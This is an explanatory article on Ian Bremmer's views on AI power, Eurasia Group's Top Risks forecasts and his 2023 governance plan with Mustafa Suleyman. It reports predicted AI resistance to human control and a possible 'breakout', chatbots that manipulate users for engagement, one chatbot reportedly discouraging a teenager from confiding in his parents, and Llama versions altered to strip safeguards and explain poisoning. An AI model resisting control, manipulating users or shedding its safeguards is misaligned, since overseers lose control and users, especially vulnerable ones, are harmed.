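# Ian Bremmer on AI safety, catastrophic risk and the concentration of power

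## Who Ian Bremmer is and why he says technology companies rival states

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, a consultancy that advises companies and investors on political risk, and its media arm, GZERO Media. GZERO is named after his best-known idea, the G-Zero world, in which no country or group of countries is able and willing to lead. The blurb for GZERO Media's podcast *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus* describes this as a world where the United States has given up the job of global policeman and nobody else wants it. Since 2021 Bremmer has argued that the largest technology companies rival states for influence, and artificial intelligence has been central to that argument since 2023. In *The geopolitics of AI*, he calls himself an enthusiast and says that AI excites him more than anything since the internet. His warnings are about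 who controls AI and what people do with it.

He makes the case in a TIME column, essays in Foreign Affairs and Project Syndicate, a weekly video called Quick Take, posts on X, and appearances at the World Economic Forum in Davos and the Munich Security Conference. According to the author's note to his TIME column *The Politics, and Geopolitics, of Artificial Intelligence*, he also teaches at Columbia University. Corporate clients pay for Eurasia Group's advice. Microsoft is GZERO's partner in Global Stage, the event series in which Bremmer has discussed AI at Davos and, as GZERO Media (2025) reported, in Abu Dhabi. Eurasia Group says that its analysis is free of political bias and of the influence of private interests. Still, readers should know about the Microsoft partnership because the company appears repeatedly in Bremmer's examples of corporate power, once or twice favorably.

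Each January, Eurasia Group publishes its flagship report, Top Risks, which lists the ten political risks the firm expects to matter most in the coming year. Bremmer writes it with Cliff Kupchan, the firm's chairman, and Eurasia Group (2026) describes it as helping investors, companies and the public. The report reflects the judgements of both men and the firm, so Bremmer's signed work is the better guide to what he thinks where the two differ.

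In a video about the 2026 edition, which AlterNet quoted, he explained that the ranking combines "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether", and that a risk must have global implications to qualify. He did not say how much weight each factor gets. Imminence matters a good deal for AI. Existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, would get the highest possible score for impact. But a forecaster who thinks it improbable before next January may well rank it below a trade dispute that is already under way. A low rank is therefore weak evidence about what Bremmer fears over twenty years.

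### The argument of 2021

Scholars usually call the world order unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on whether it has one, two or several great powers. In "The Technopolar Moment", an October 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, Bremmer proposed counting companies as well as states. In a technopolar order, large technology companies hold some of the powers that only states once held. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) highlighted his argument that people should start thinking of the biggest of these companies "as similar to states".

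Bremmer grants that powerful companies are nothing new. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his own summary of the essay, mentions the East India Company, Exxon and J. P. Morgan. He argues that all of them worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge even when business had captured policy. Technology companies, by contrast, made a new space. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) says they build it from the ground up, write its rules, run its algorithms and own its data, and he calls this combination sovereignty. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that the same firms supply a growing share of what modern economies run on, from phones and cloud computing to payments and logistics. If both points hold, these companies gain power whenever some part of life moves online, without having to seize it.

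Bremmer's evidence in 2021 came from two emergencies. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government had told the companies to do this. When Russian hackers broke into American government agencies in the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft found the intruders before the National Security Agency did. Axios noted that many critics blamed Facebook for helping people to organise the riot. That criticism concerns how Facebook used its power, so it does not refute Bremmer's claim. He had set aside the question of whether the companies acted responsibly.

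Bremmer thought that how each company used this power would depend on how it saw its relation to the state. He distinguished three outlooks and linked each to a possible future.

Globalist companies want governments to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere. Apple was Bremmer's main example. If they prevailed, the United States and China would avoid a technology cold war, and Europe would gain influence because it writes the most thoughtful rules. National champions tie themselves to their home government, as Lockheed did in the twentieth century. He put Huawei in this group, along with Microsoft for the most part and Amazon to a degree. Their victory would mean a technology cold war in which companies on both sides align with their governments and other countries have to choose a side. Techno-utopians expect the state to become irrelevant. The best example was Vitalik Buterin,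 a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, followed closely by Elon Musk's space ventures and Mark Zuckerberg's "metaverse". Bremmer found this third future the hardest to picture, since it depends on what exactly the utopians win. If they succeeded with currency, central banks would matter less and the dollar would lose its special place.

Bremmer conceded in the summary that states "have levers to rein in Big Tech", because the companies' servers, data centres, money and staff all sit on some state's territory. He treated whether states were able and willing to use those levers as a separate question.

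### What he changed in 2025

Bremmer returned to the subject in *The Technopolar Paradox*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 May 2025. The essay opens with the case he has since used most fully to explain what he means.

In February 2022 Russian forces were advancing on Kyiv, and attacks on Ukraine's networks threatened to leave its army without communications. Within days Musk's company SpaceX delivered thousands of terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and switched on coverage at no cost, which kept Ukraine online. Months later Kyiv asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels there with submarine drones. Musk refused, saying that he feared a major escalation. The Pentagon argued Ukraine's case but could not change his mind. Musk, a private citizen, was able to stop a military operation because Ukraine's government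 had come to depend on a service that only he could extend.

The story shows clearly how dependence on a company gives it a veto. It is weaker evidence about whether a determined state could have overruled Musk, because in Bremmer's account the Pentagon made a request and nobody in Washington gave an order.

Bremmer argues that AI widened the gap further. Only a handful of firms can assemble the computing power, data and specialised engineers needed to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those firms alone, he writes, determine what their models can do and "how, where, and by whom they are used". In a shorter companion piece, GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he adds that no government can move fast enough to rein them in, and that any rules it did write would be out of date by the time they were introduced.

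Bremmer's main revision was to the three futures. He concluded that none of them had arrived and that the world had split instead. In the "technopolar" United States, technology companies and their owners increasingly shape national policy, while in China the Communist Party has taken full control of the technology sector. He dates China's shift to 2020 and the crackdown on Jack Ma of Alibaba. Most other countries have to lean towards one or the other.

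He gives two reasons for the American half. The practical reason is that earlier internet platforms grew with little help from government, but AI, space, biotechnology and quantum computing need state backing to reach full scale, which made good relations with Washington necessary and control over it valuable. The ideological reason is that some of the men he had called techno-utopians, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel above all, had turned against democratic government and now wanted to run the state they once hoped to escape. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, an office with access to federal data and power over federal staff. Bremmer calls this "a leveraged buyout". He also cautioned that the alliance "may yet fray", since Musk had already signalled that he would step back and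 populists in Trump's coalition detested the technology billionaires.

In 2021 Bremmer asked whether technology companies would displace states. By 2025 he was asking whether open societies could survive a fusion of companies and states, and he thought that who held power might matter less than how far they could centralise it. The paradox in his title is that a technology that early enthusiasts expected to spread power may be concentrating it.

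### Who holds the switch

Other scholars of international relations rejected the thesis from the start, including Stephen Walt of Harvard, who argued against it in Foreign Policy within weeks of the first essay. In the passages that appear in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that companies exist inside rules that governments make and enforce. Governments grant companies limited liability, and American law shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Huawei suddenly could not buy chips because a government had blocked the sales. He adds that states keep the legitimate use of force, and that people turn to them in an emergency, not to technology executives such as Tim Cook.

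Daniel Drezner, a professor at Tufts University, made a similar case from the news of 2022 in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He pointed out that Beijing would sooner have let TikTok shut down than let an American firm buy its algorithm. Washington restricted chip exports even though the rules hurt Apple and Intel, which Bremmer would call globalist companies. Even Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to promise the European Union that he would respect its rules. Marxists say the state depends structurally on capital, and Drezner replies that capital depends on the state at least as much. Energy also gives states leverage. Bremmer's own firm, Eurasia Group, warned in *Top Risks 2026* that America might build the best models and still lose the market to China if China can power and deploy AI at scale.

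Events in June 2026 came close to testing the dispute. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary framework for new models and, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* stresses, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The company had to deny its most powerful class of models to "any foreign national", as Froman quotes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, whether inside or outside the United States and including its own foreign employees. That covered two new models, Mythos 5 and its toned-down consumer version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it shut both models down for everybody. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes the result as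 a de facto global shutdown. About two weeks later Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. The department then lifted the controls, and Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, reported that Fable 5 would return to the public on 1 July.

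This is about the strongest evidence Walt and Drezner could have. One letter from one department decided who could use a frontier model, a decision Bremmer had assigned to the companies alone. The letter took effect at once and affected users on every continent. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat concluded that if the world's economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, the US government will hold the on-off switch.

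The lesson is limited because the ban had a weak legal basis and was short. Lawfare noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and a Harvard Law Review blog essay examined why the export regulations fit such an order badly. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, reads the reversal as a sign that Washington could not keep one company's models off the market while competitors offered models with comparable abilities. That reading is fair but incomplete. Commerce lifted the ban only after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, so the government still gained something from it.

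The power did not lapse in July either. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only, and R Street, a free-market group, says much the same of the June directive. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders were unsure even which models it covers. A few days later Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, saw export controls as a way to restrain the companies in future.

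Bremmer's closest answer to all this came earlier, in a section of the 2025 essay headed "Revenge of the Nation-State". There he concedes most of what his critics say about export controls, subsidies and Beijing's control over its companies, and describes Washington's own turn towards state control as real but "far less complete" than China's. He can also point to a qualification in the same essay, where he wrote that *politically endorsed* technology companies enjoy impunity. Anthropic was plainly not one of them. In February 2026 it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

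This defence saves part of the thesis but weakens the rest. If the companies' impunity depends on the president's favour, he can take their power away, and "sovereignty" is the wrong word for it. The 2025 essay describes technologists influencing the state more than the state influences them. In June the state was the one exerting influence, which resembles the national-champion future Bremmer described in 2021, in which American companies, like Chinese ones, have to align with their government. Top Risks 2026, which Bremmer and Kupchan published five months before the letter to Anthropic, came closer still. Under its sixth risk, "State capitalism with American characteristics", it described a president who rewards businesses that align with him and disadvantages those that do not, often under national security pretexts.

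His argument about speed has held up better. In November 2026 Bremmer interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, for a GZERO Media programme. *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) introduced the programme with the claim that governments are struggling to keep up. Buchanan called for stronger regulation and said that the race with China makes it harder to slow down. By then Washington had shown that it could switch off a model by letter, but it had not yet published rules for when it would do so again.

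## The Top Risks reports on disinformation and harmful business models, 2023 to 2026

Every edition of Top Risks since 2023 has carried an entry on AI, and that entry has dropped from third place to eighth.

| Year | Entry | Rank | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Weapons of Mass Disruption | 3 | Cheap false content in the hands of demagogues and autocrats |
| 2024 | Ungoverned AI | 4 | Rules that lag behind the technology, and election disinformation |
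| 2025 | AI unbound | 8 | Weaker safeguards, autonomous systems and accidents |
| 2026 | AI eats its users | 8 | Products that exploit the people who use them |

The entries suggest that Bremmer had not come to worry less about AI, despite its drop in the rankings. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025), which ranked AI eighth, was the first edition to mention an uncontrollable AI "breakout". The 2023 entry, which ranked third, did not mention one. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) rank AI one place below deflation in China, but in the report's opening letter they call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created".

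AI's rank partly reflects the reports' one-year horizon, since imminence counts towards the rank. The 2024 entry called AI a "gray rhino", meaning a large and visible threat that people neglect. According to the entry, AI might or might not disrupt markets or geopolitics that year, "but sooner or later it will". AI's rank also depends on the other risks in the report. In Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025), three of the seven risks above AI came directly from Donald Trump's return to office.

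A one-year list can understate risks that experts expect to become more serious later. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts to assess 33 risks, and it reported the results for 2026, 2028 and 2036. Adverse outcomes of AI rose more in rank between the short and the long term than any other risk.

### Cheap content and rogue actors

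Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) appeared about five weeks after ChatGPT's public release. It argues that generative AI lets anyone with modest technical skill make a convincing picture, recording or article from a few sentences of instruction. Once content costs almost nothing to make, its volume grows until most citizens can no longer reliably tell fact from fiction. Social media platforms then spread it widely because they are built to maximise engagement. The report concludes that as disinformation (false content spread on purpose to deceive) flourishes, people lose the trust on which commerce and democracy depend.

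Demagogues could use the new tools to cheaply run large numbers of humanlike bots that promote fringe candidates and conspiracy theories. Autocrats would benefit too. Eurasia Group expected Russia to aim new influence operations at NATO countries, with Poland's parliamentary election as the most obvious target, and China to tighten surveillance of its own citizens and spread propaganda among Chinese speakers overseas. In business, someone impersonating an executive could trigger a sell-off of the company's shares, and an activist or a rival could fake widespread public anger by generating enough reviews, posts and letters.

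According to the entry, American business models were to blame. The United States had once exported democracy but had unintentionally become the main exporter of tools that undermine it.

Bremmer repeated the case through that winter. "The risks at the top of this list are aging dictators and tech bros," he said in CBS News' *Top geopolitical risks for 2023 include Russia, "weapons of mass disruption"* (2023). According to GZERO Media, he warned at Davos that AI tools "can become weapons in the wrong hands" and that rogue actors were more powerful than ever.

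At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February, he described two more concrete scenarios (Warner, 2023, *AI is a 'weapon of mass disruption', Ian Bremmer warns*). The first drew on the GameStop episode of 2021, when small investors on Reddit drove up the struggling retailer's share price by 1,600%. Bremmer asked what would happen if highly credible bots drove a similar campaign and brought down a big company. In the second, someone used generative AI to push a major campaign against vaccines during a new pandemic. He predicted that effective regulation would come only after a crisis, which would come "in short order".

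Within a year of that last prediction, the White House had issued an executive order on AI and the European Union had agreed its AI Act, and neither followed a disaster of the sort Bremmer had described. This counts against the prediction, but he could reply that he had said *effective* regulation, and Eurasia Group judged both measures too weak a year later.

### The elections of 2024

Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024) made the forecast specific enough to test. Most of the entry explains why rules would fall behind. Governments would settle for the least that everyone could accept, and their attention would drift to wars and the economy. Companies and states would abandon voluntary commitments once the rewards for doing so grew. The technology would keep improving too fast for any of them to keep up. (The entry expected OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2024; the model was released in August 2025.)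 The entry also predicted that advanced AI would spread to new countries and companies, and that openly available models would help rogue actors develop weapons.

Top Risks 2024 predicted that domestic and foreign actors, especially Russia, would use generative AI to "sow political chaos on an unprecedented scale" in a year when four billion people could vote. It also said that AI-made, algorithm-driven disinformation was more likely than anything else to cause a crisis in global democracy.

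Bremmer had a different emphasis when he spoke about the subject at the Munich Security Conference that February. His remarks in GZERO Media's *How to protect elections in the age of AI* (2024) are mostly about the United States, whose coming election he called "maximally distrust-laden". He thought it would be really hard to hold a vote that the whole population regarded as legitimate. On this view, AI makes an existing problem worse. At the same conference, Microsoft and other technology companies signed an accord to combat AI-related election interference.

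The most direct test of the forecast is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they identified the purpose of the AI use and estimated how much it would have cost to make similar content without AI. They found that half of the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply.

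Bremmer and Kupchan were right in 2023 that the price of fabrication would collapse, but the 2024 presidential campaign suggests that cost was never what held disinformation back. In January 2024 a political consultant commissioned a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for one dollar. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. According to the security researcher Bruce Schneier, two of the major falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal relief after two hurricanes, spread without much help from AI.

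The 78 cases are a limited sample, though, because they include only those that journalists found. They leave out covert operations that went undetected, and a count of cases does not measure how many people believed them. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions did not come true but finds too little data to conclude that AI did not matter. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher, Schiff, who thinks deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and entrenching misleading impressions of candidates.

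Bremmer's own company, GZERO Media, graded the forecast leniently. *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* restated it as a prediction about governance and left out the claim about global democracy. It said AI had distorted politics "in places like Romania, South Korea, and Pakistan", but gave no measure of how much, and added that far greater disruptions surely lay ahead. The forecast did well on governance, but the evidence so far does not support its claim of "unprecedented scale".

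*Don't Panic Yet*, a longer Knight institute review of the evidence, argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it. Bremmer feared that deepfakes would do the same damage.

The flood of AI disinformation may have come later than Bremmer expected. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* found that most state laws on political deepfakes only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell called legislation a noble effort that would end up "addressing yesterday's problems". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the platforms to renew the election commitments they made in 2024.

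### Persuasion by conversation

Studies of deepfakes say little about chatbots that argue with people one at a time, and here the experiments give Bremmer more support.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

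Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried the same thing with candidates. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading contenders. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier research found for television-style advertisements. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters shifted by around ten points.

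The participants had agreed to have a political conversation, which few voters would do with a campaign's bot. Getting people to listen is the hard part of political persuasion, and a company with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already talk to every day has done that. The owners of ordinary chatbots may therefore matter more than the makers of fake videos. By 2026 Bremmer had turned his attention to those owners.

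### Weaker safeguards in 2025

The 2025 entry, "AI unbound", is the closest of the four to the usual concerns of AI safety. It described governments pulling back from regulating AI. Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order, which he did on his first day in office. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments for the most expensive models. The AI Safety Summit, which Britain had launched, had become the "AI Action Summit" when it moved to Paris. The entry also predicted that new models would pursue goals with little supervision, and that the most advanced would show "increasing signs of resistance to human control". Its examples of accidents were fairly mundane: an AI that disrupts global logistics while optimising supply chains, or trading programs whose interactions crash a market.

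On the day of publication, Bremmer said in TED's *The Biggest Global Risks for 2025* (2025) that people were altering Llama, Meta's openly available model, to remove its restrictions. He said members of his staff had downloaded altered versions and got one to explain how to poison somebody. With regulation this far behind, he said, people would learn "where things break when they break". In Munich in 2026, according to GZERO Media, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI.

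In *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, GZERO Media called this the hardest of the ten forecasts to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and said it might have been "a bit early". The reasons it gave are odd, because they concern China's success in obtaining chips and in controlling AI's effect on its own politics, and neither has much to do with accidents or with models that resist control.

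### "AI eats its users"

The 2026 entry begins with the finances of AI. Cumulative AI-driven investment was likely to pass $3 trillion by 2030, and share prices assumed that AI would rapidly transform the economy. Bremmer and Kupchan doubted that this transformation would come in time. Even the most advanced models still hallucinated, stating false things as fact, and they excelled at some tasks but were unreliable at others. Only about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, according to the Census Bureau. Revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify the valuations, while some developers were preparing to go public and facing competition from cheaper Chinese models.

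Bremmer and Kupchan write that, with no rules to stop them, some companies would exploit their users for revenue through aggressive use of personal data, advertisements inside conversations, erotica, and algorithms that maximise engagement whatever the psychological harm. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's account of how platforms decay, in which a company attracts people with a good free product, locks them in, then makes the product worse to extract more from them.

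They expect AI to do more damage than social media did, because people confide in it. A companion that has learned somebody's insecurities can recommend products that exploit them, and the user cannot tell advice from advertising. "AI programs your behavior, shapes your thoughts, and mediates your reality," they write. Young people would miss out on normal social development, adults would lose the habit of concentrating, and democracy would have too few citizens who can think for themselves. In *The Top 10 Global Risks for 2026*, a column for TIME, Bremmer (2026) wrote that the near-term threat to people is their own decline as thinking, feeling and social beings, not a superhuman machine.

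Much of this follows a conversation Bremmer had in late 2025 with Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, they discuss "chat bait", in which a chatbot ends an answer with an offer the user didn't ask for. Bremmer says the purpose is to keep users engaged, and the report uses the same example. He also asks why regulators demand evidence of safety for a new vaccine or a modified food but not for a product that affects children's minds.

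Harris's organisation had advised on three cases involving young people and suicide. One concerned Sewell Setzer, aged 14, who had formed a relationship with a character on Character.AI. Another concerned Adam Raine, aged 16. According to Harris, he had used ChatGPT for homework before he began to confide in it, and it discouraged him from talking to his parents. Harris is an advocate as well as a witness, and a few cases cannot show how common such harm is. Bremmer added that the companies do not want these outcomes. He also disagreed with Harris in part, calling a pause or slowdown in AI development "an utterly impossible position to take".

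The two men disagreed about companies' motives, which matters for the forecast. Bremmer thought they were chasing profit and their next round of funding. Harris thought they were racing to build general intelligence first, and that heavy use helps them by impressing investors and supplying training data. If Harris is right, companies have reason to keep people hooked even without advertising and even when business is good.

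Bremmer and Kupchan's claim that AI would disappoint is the step in their argument that has aged worst. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A technology that improves this quickly can earn a great deal from employers, so its makers have less need to exploit teenagers for revenue. The adoption figure was also a weak guide to how much work AI was doing, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

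Their complaint about hallucination has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), published in November, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The fault persists in some of the strongest models, but the low scores suggest that developers can greatly reduce it.

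Several of the predicted business practices existed before the report came out. Companions were already popular, and Bremmer and Kupchan noted that major platforms were experimenting with advertisements. OpenAI then began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model says. If the company keeps to that, users can tell the advertisements from the advice, and the worst part of the prediction has not come true. Anthropic announced the same month that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising. OpenAI's chief executive had promised erotica for verified adults by December 2025, but the company postponed it.

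The entry's evidence for the social harm is weaker than its confident tone suggests. It relies mainly on a survey of 1,030 people by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Of the high-school students surveyed, 42% said that they or their friends had used AI for mental health support. The figures for companionship and for escape from real life were also 42%, and 19% reported romantic relationships. Including friends inflates these figures, because several classmates can report the same heavy user. The entry also cites falling literacy and numeracy scores across the West, but much of that decline came before chatbots were in common use.

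Bremmer and Kupchan warned about the stock market in a separate box. They wrote that AI-linked shares had produced nearly 75% of the market's gains in 2025. They declined to predict a crash but said one on the scale of 2000 could cut household wealth by 8% and tip the United States into recession.

They insist that none of the harm to users is inevitable, and cite as proof China, whose government restricts consumer AI designed to maximise engagement. They write that Xi Jinping regards personal chatbots as "spiritual opium". Bremmer told Harris that he could not understand "a race with China on something that China isn't deploying". He overstated the contrast, since ByteDance and MiniMax both offer companion apps to Chinese users, and Beijing did not publish draft rules for humanlike chatbots until December 2025.

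## The 2023 plan to govern AI with companies and China at the table

In 2023, Bremmer proposed a plan for the dangers that he and Kupchan were ranking each January. He wrote it with Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot. In *The AI Power Paradox*, which Foreign Affairs published that August, they called for new international institutions to govern AI and wanted both the leading companies and China to take part.

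Bremmer and Suleyman named the approach techno-prudentialism, after macroprudential financial regulation. Macroprudential regulators watch for dangers to the whole financial system, such as one bank's failure bringing down others, and try to reduce them without stopping banks from lending. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted institutions that would reduce AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation. In *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, his summary of the essay for GZERO Media, Bremmer added that this should happen "without getting bogged down by everyday politics and geopolitics".

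### Why ordinary rules fall behind

The paradox in the title is that AI creates problems for governments and, as it improves, makes those problems harder to solve. Bremmer and Suleyman think this is mainly because the technology advances quickly, costs little to copy, has both civilian and military uses, and is controlled by companies.

They wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, a ten-billion-fold increase. Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every two years, gives a 32-fold increase over a decade. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers got much of the growth in training compute by buying more chips. Lawmakers are far slower than either. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate online platforms, and its AI Act was due to apply in full only from 2026.

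Copying a model costs almost nothing. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its release in March 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with free models less than a sixtieth of its size. In a Quick Take video, Bremmer said that about a hundred people (he gave no source for the figure) had both the knowledge and the technology to deploy a smallpox virus, and that AI would soon push the number "way up".

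The same AI systems can also serve both civilian and military ends. Software that drives a car can drive a tank, and a program that diagnoses diseases might be able to create one. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a short version of the argument in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, notes that uranium enrichment also has both uses but is so complex and expensive that few can attempt it.

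Finally, a handful of companies controlled the technology outside China, which is the technopolar order applied to AI. Bremmer and Suleyman did not know whether the leading firms would keep their advantage or cheap copying would spread AI to many smaller developers. Much of their plan depends on the answer, because governments can negotiate with five companies but not with everyone who has downloaded a model.

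### Five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman expected any detailed rule to go out of date quickly, so they began with principles.

| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Prevent the gravest harms in advance, since some may be irreversible | A developer has to prove that its system is reasonably safe |
| Agile | Correct the rules as the technology changes | Regulators avoid rigid laws that may be irrelevant within months |
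| Inclusive | Involve everyone whose cooperation the rules need | AI companies attend summits and sign international agreements |
| Impermeable | Leave no country, company or part of the supply chain outside | Members find it easy to join and costly to leave |
| Targeted | Fit the tool to the risk | Governments restrict chip sales to keep chips from dangerous buyers, and police data collection to protect privacy |

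Under the inclusive principle, the most unusual one, companies would help write the rules that bound them. They would not have the rights of states, and states would keep the final veto. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that regulators had given earlier technology firms too much freedom and then punished them harshly for misusing it, which helped nobody. They also wanted scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups to take part. They cited the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings such organisations together with large technology companies, as an example of a suitable forum.

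The impermeable principle is the hardest to satisfy. Bremmer and Suleyman thought AI safety depended on the worst-governed participant, because a single "breakout" model could do enormous damage anywhere. On that view, universal membership is essential, whereas in climate policy partial participation still helps because every country's cuts count towards the total. But an agreement that needs every country's consent is slow to negotiate and amend, while the agile principle calls for rules that can change within months, and they never explained how to satisfy both principles.

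### Three institutions

The simplest of the three proposed institutions was a scientific panel modeled on the UN's climate panel. Bremmer's summary calls it an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Independent scientists would regularly assess what AI can do, what risks it poses and which policies might help. They could advise governments but not instruct them. The panel would have to work much faster than the climate panel, which takes several years to complete each full assessment.

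Bremmer and Suleyman argued that the United States and China would need a separate arrangement, with safeguards that a third party might propose and police. They thought nuclear treaties were a poor model for AI in general, because private companies hold the technology and anyone can copy it. Data centres can't be copied that way, and the two proposed applying the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to them and to the advanced chips inside. They acknowledged that this would do little about existing models, since running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it.

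A third body, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would handle crises. It would copy the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministers and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate their responses. The new board would have the support of national regulators and international standard-setting bodies, and would deal directly with the largest technology companies. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. A PBS interview about the proposal compares this with the response to the 2008 financial crisis and notes that the United States and China already sit together in the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements.

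The Financial Stability Board is a weaker precedent than Bremmer and Suleyman needed. It has no private banks as members, so it offers no precedent for including companies. It also cannot compel its members to act, whereas the new board could order a model removed from the internet. Even that power might achieve little, because people could keep the copies they had already made. The board would have to act before a model's release, so it would need access to models still in development. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed giving regulators such access through an audit system, but did not say how the board would get it from a company in a country that refused.

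### Why neither superpower slows alone

Bremmer and Suleyman considered the relationship between the United States and China the most important in AI. They wrote that both governments treat AI as a zero-sum contest that will give the winner a decisive advantage for decades, and that each fears the other's lead more than anything AI might do to its own society.

Suppose Washington believes that a six-month pause would make AI safer. If Beijing carries on, Washington loses six months of its lead, and it has no reliable way to check what Beijing is doing. Beijing faces the same choice, so both press ahead, even if a joint pause would leave each better off. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that both governments saw a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

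They proposed starting with problems both sides could work on together without either losing its lead. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have systems that could threaten a state, so the two governments could cooperate to stop openly available models from providing instructions for making chemical weapons or pandemic pathogens.

Some specialists dispute the premise. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, said the belief that China would race on to victory if America slowed down was "complete BS". On a panel with Bremmer at Davos in January 2025, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University described a Chinese strategy that emphasised applications of AI over direct rivalry with the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?* (2025). If they are right, the United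 States would lose less by holding back than Washington thinks. An official who found this plausible would still want to verify it, which is a reason to begin with inspection.

On the same panel, Bremmer described American policy as an effort to contain China and stay ahead in technology, but he was more worried about institutions. At another Davos event that week, recorded in GZERO Media's *Can the US still lead AI innovation while cutting global ties?*, he said the country doing most to advance AI was also "withdrawing from global responsibilities and architecture that it created". The 2023 plan had assumed that Washington would want such institutions.

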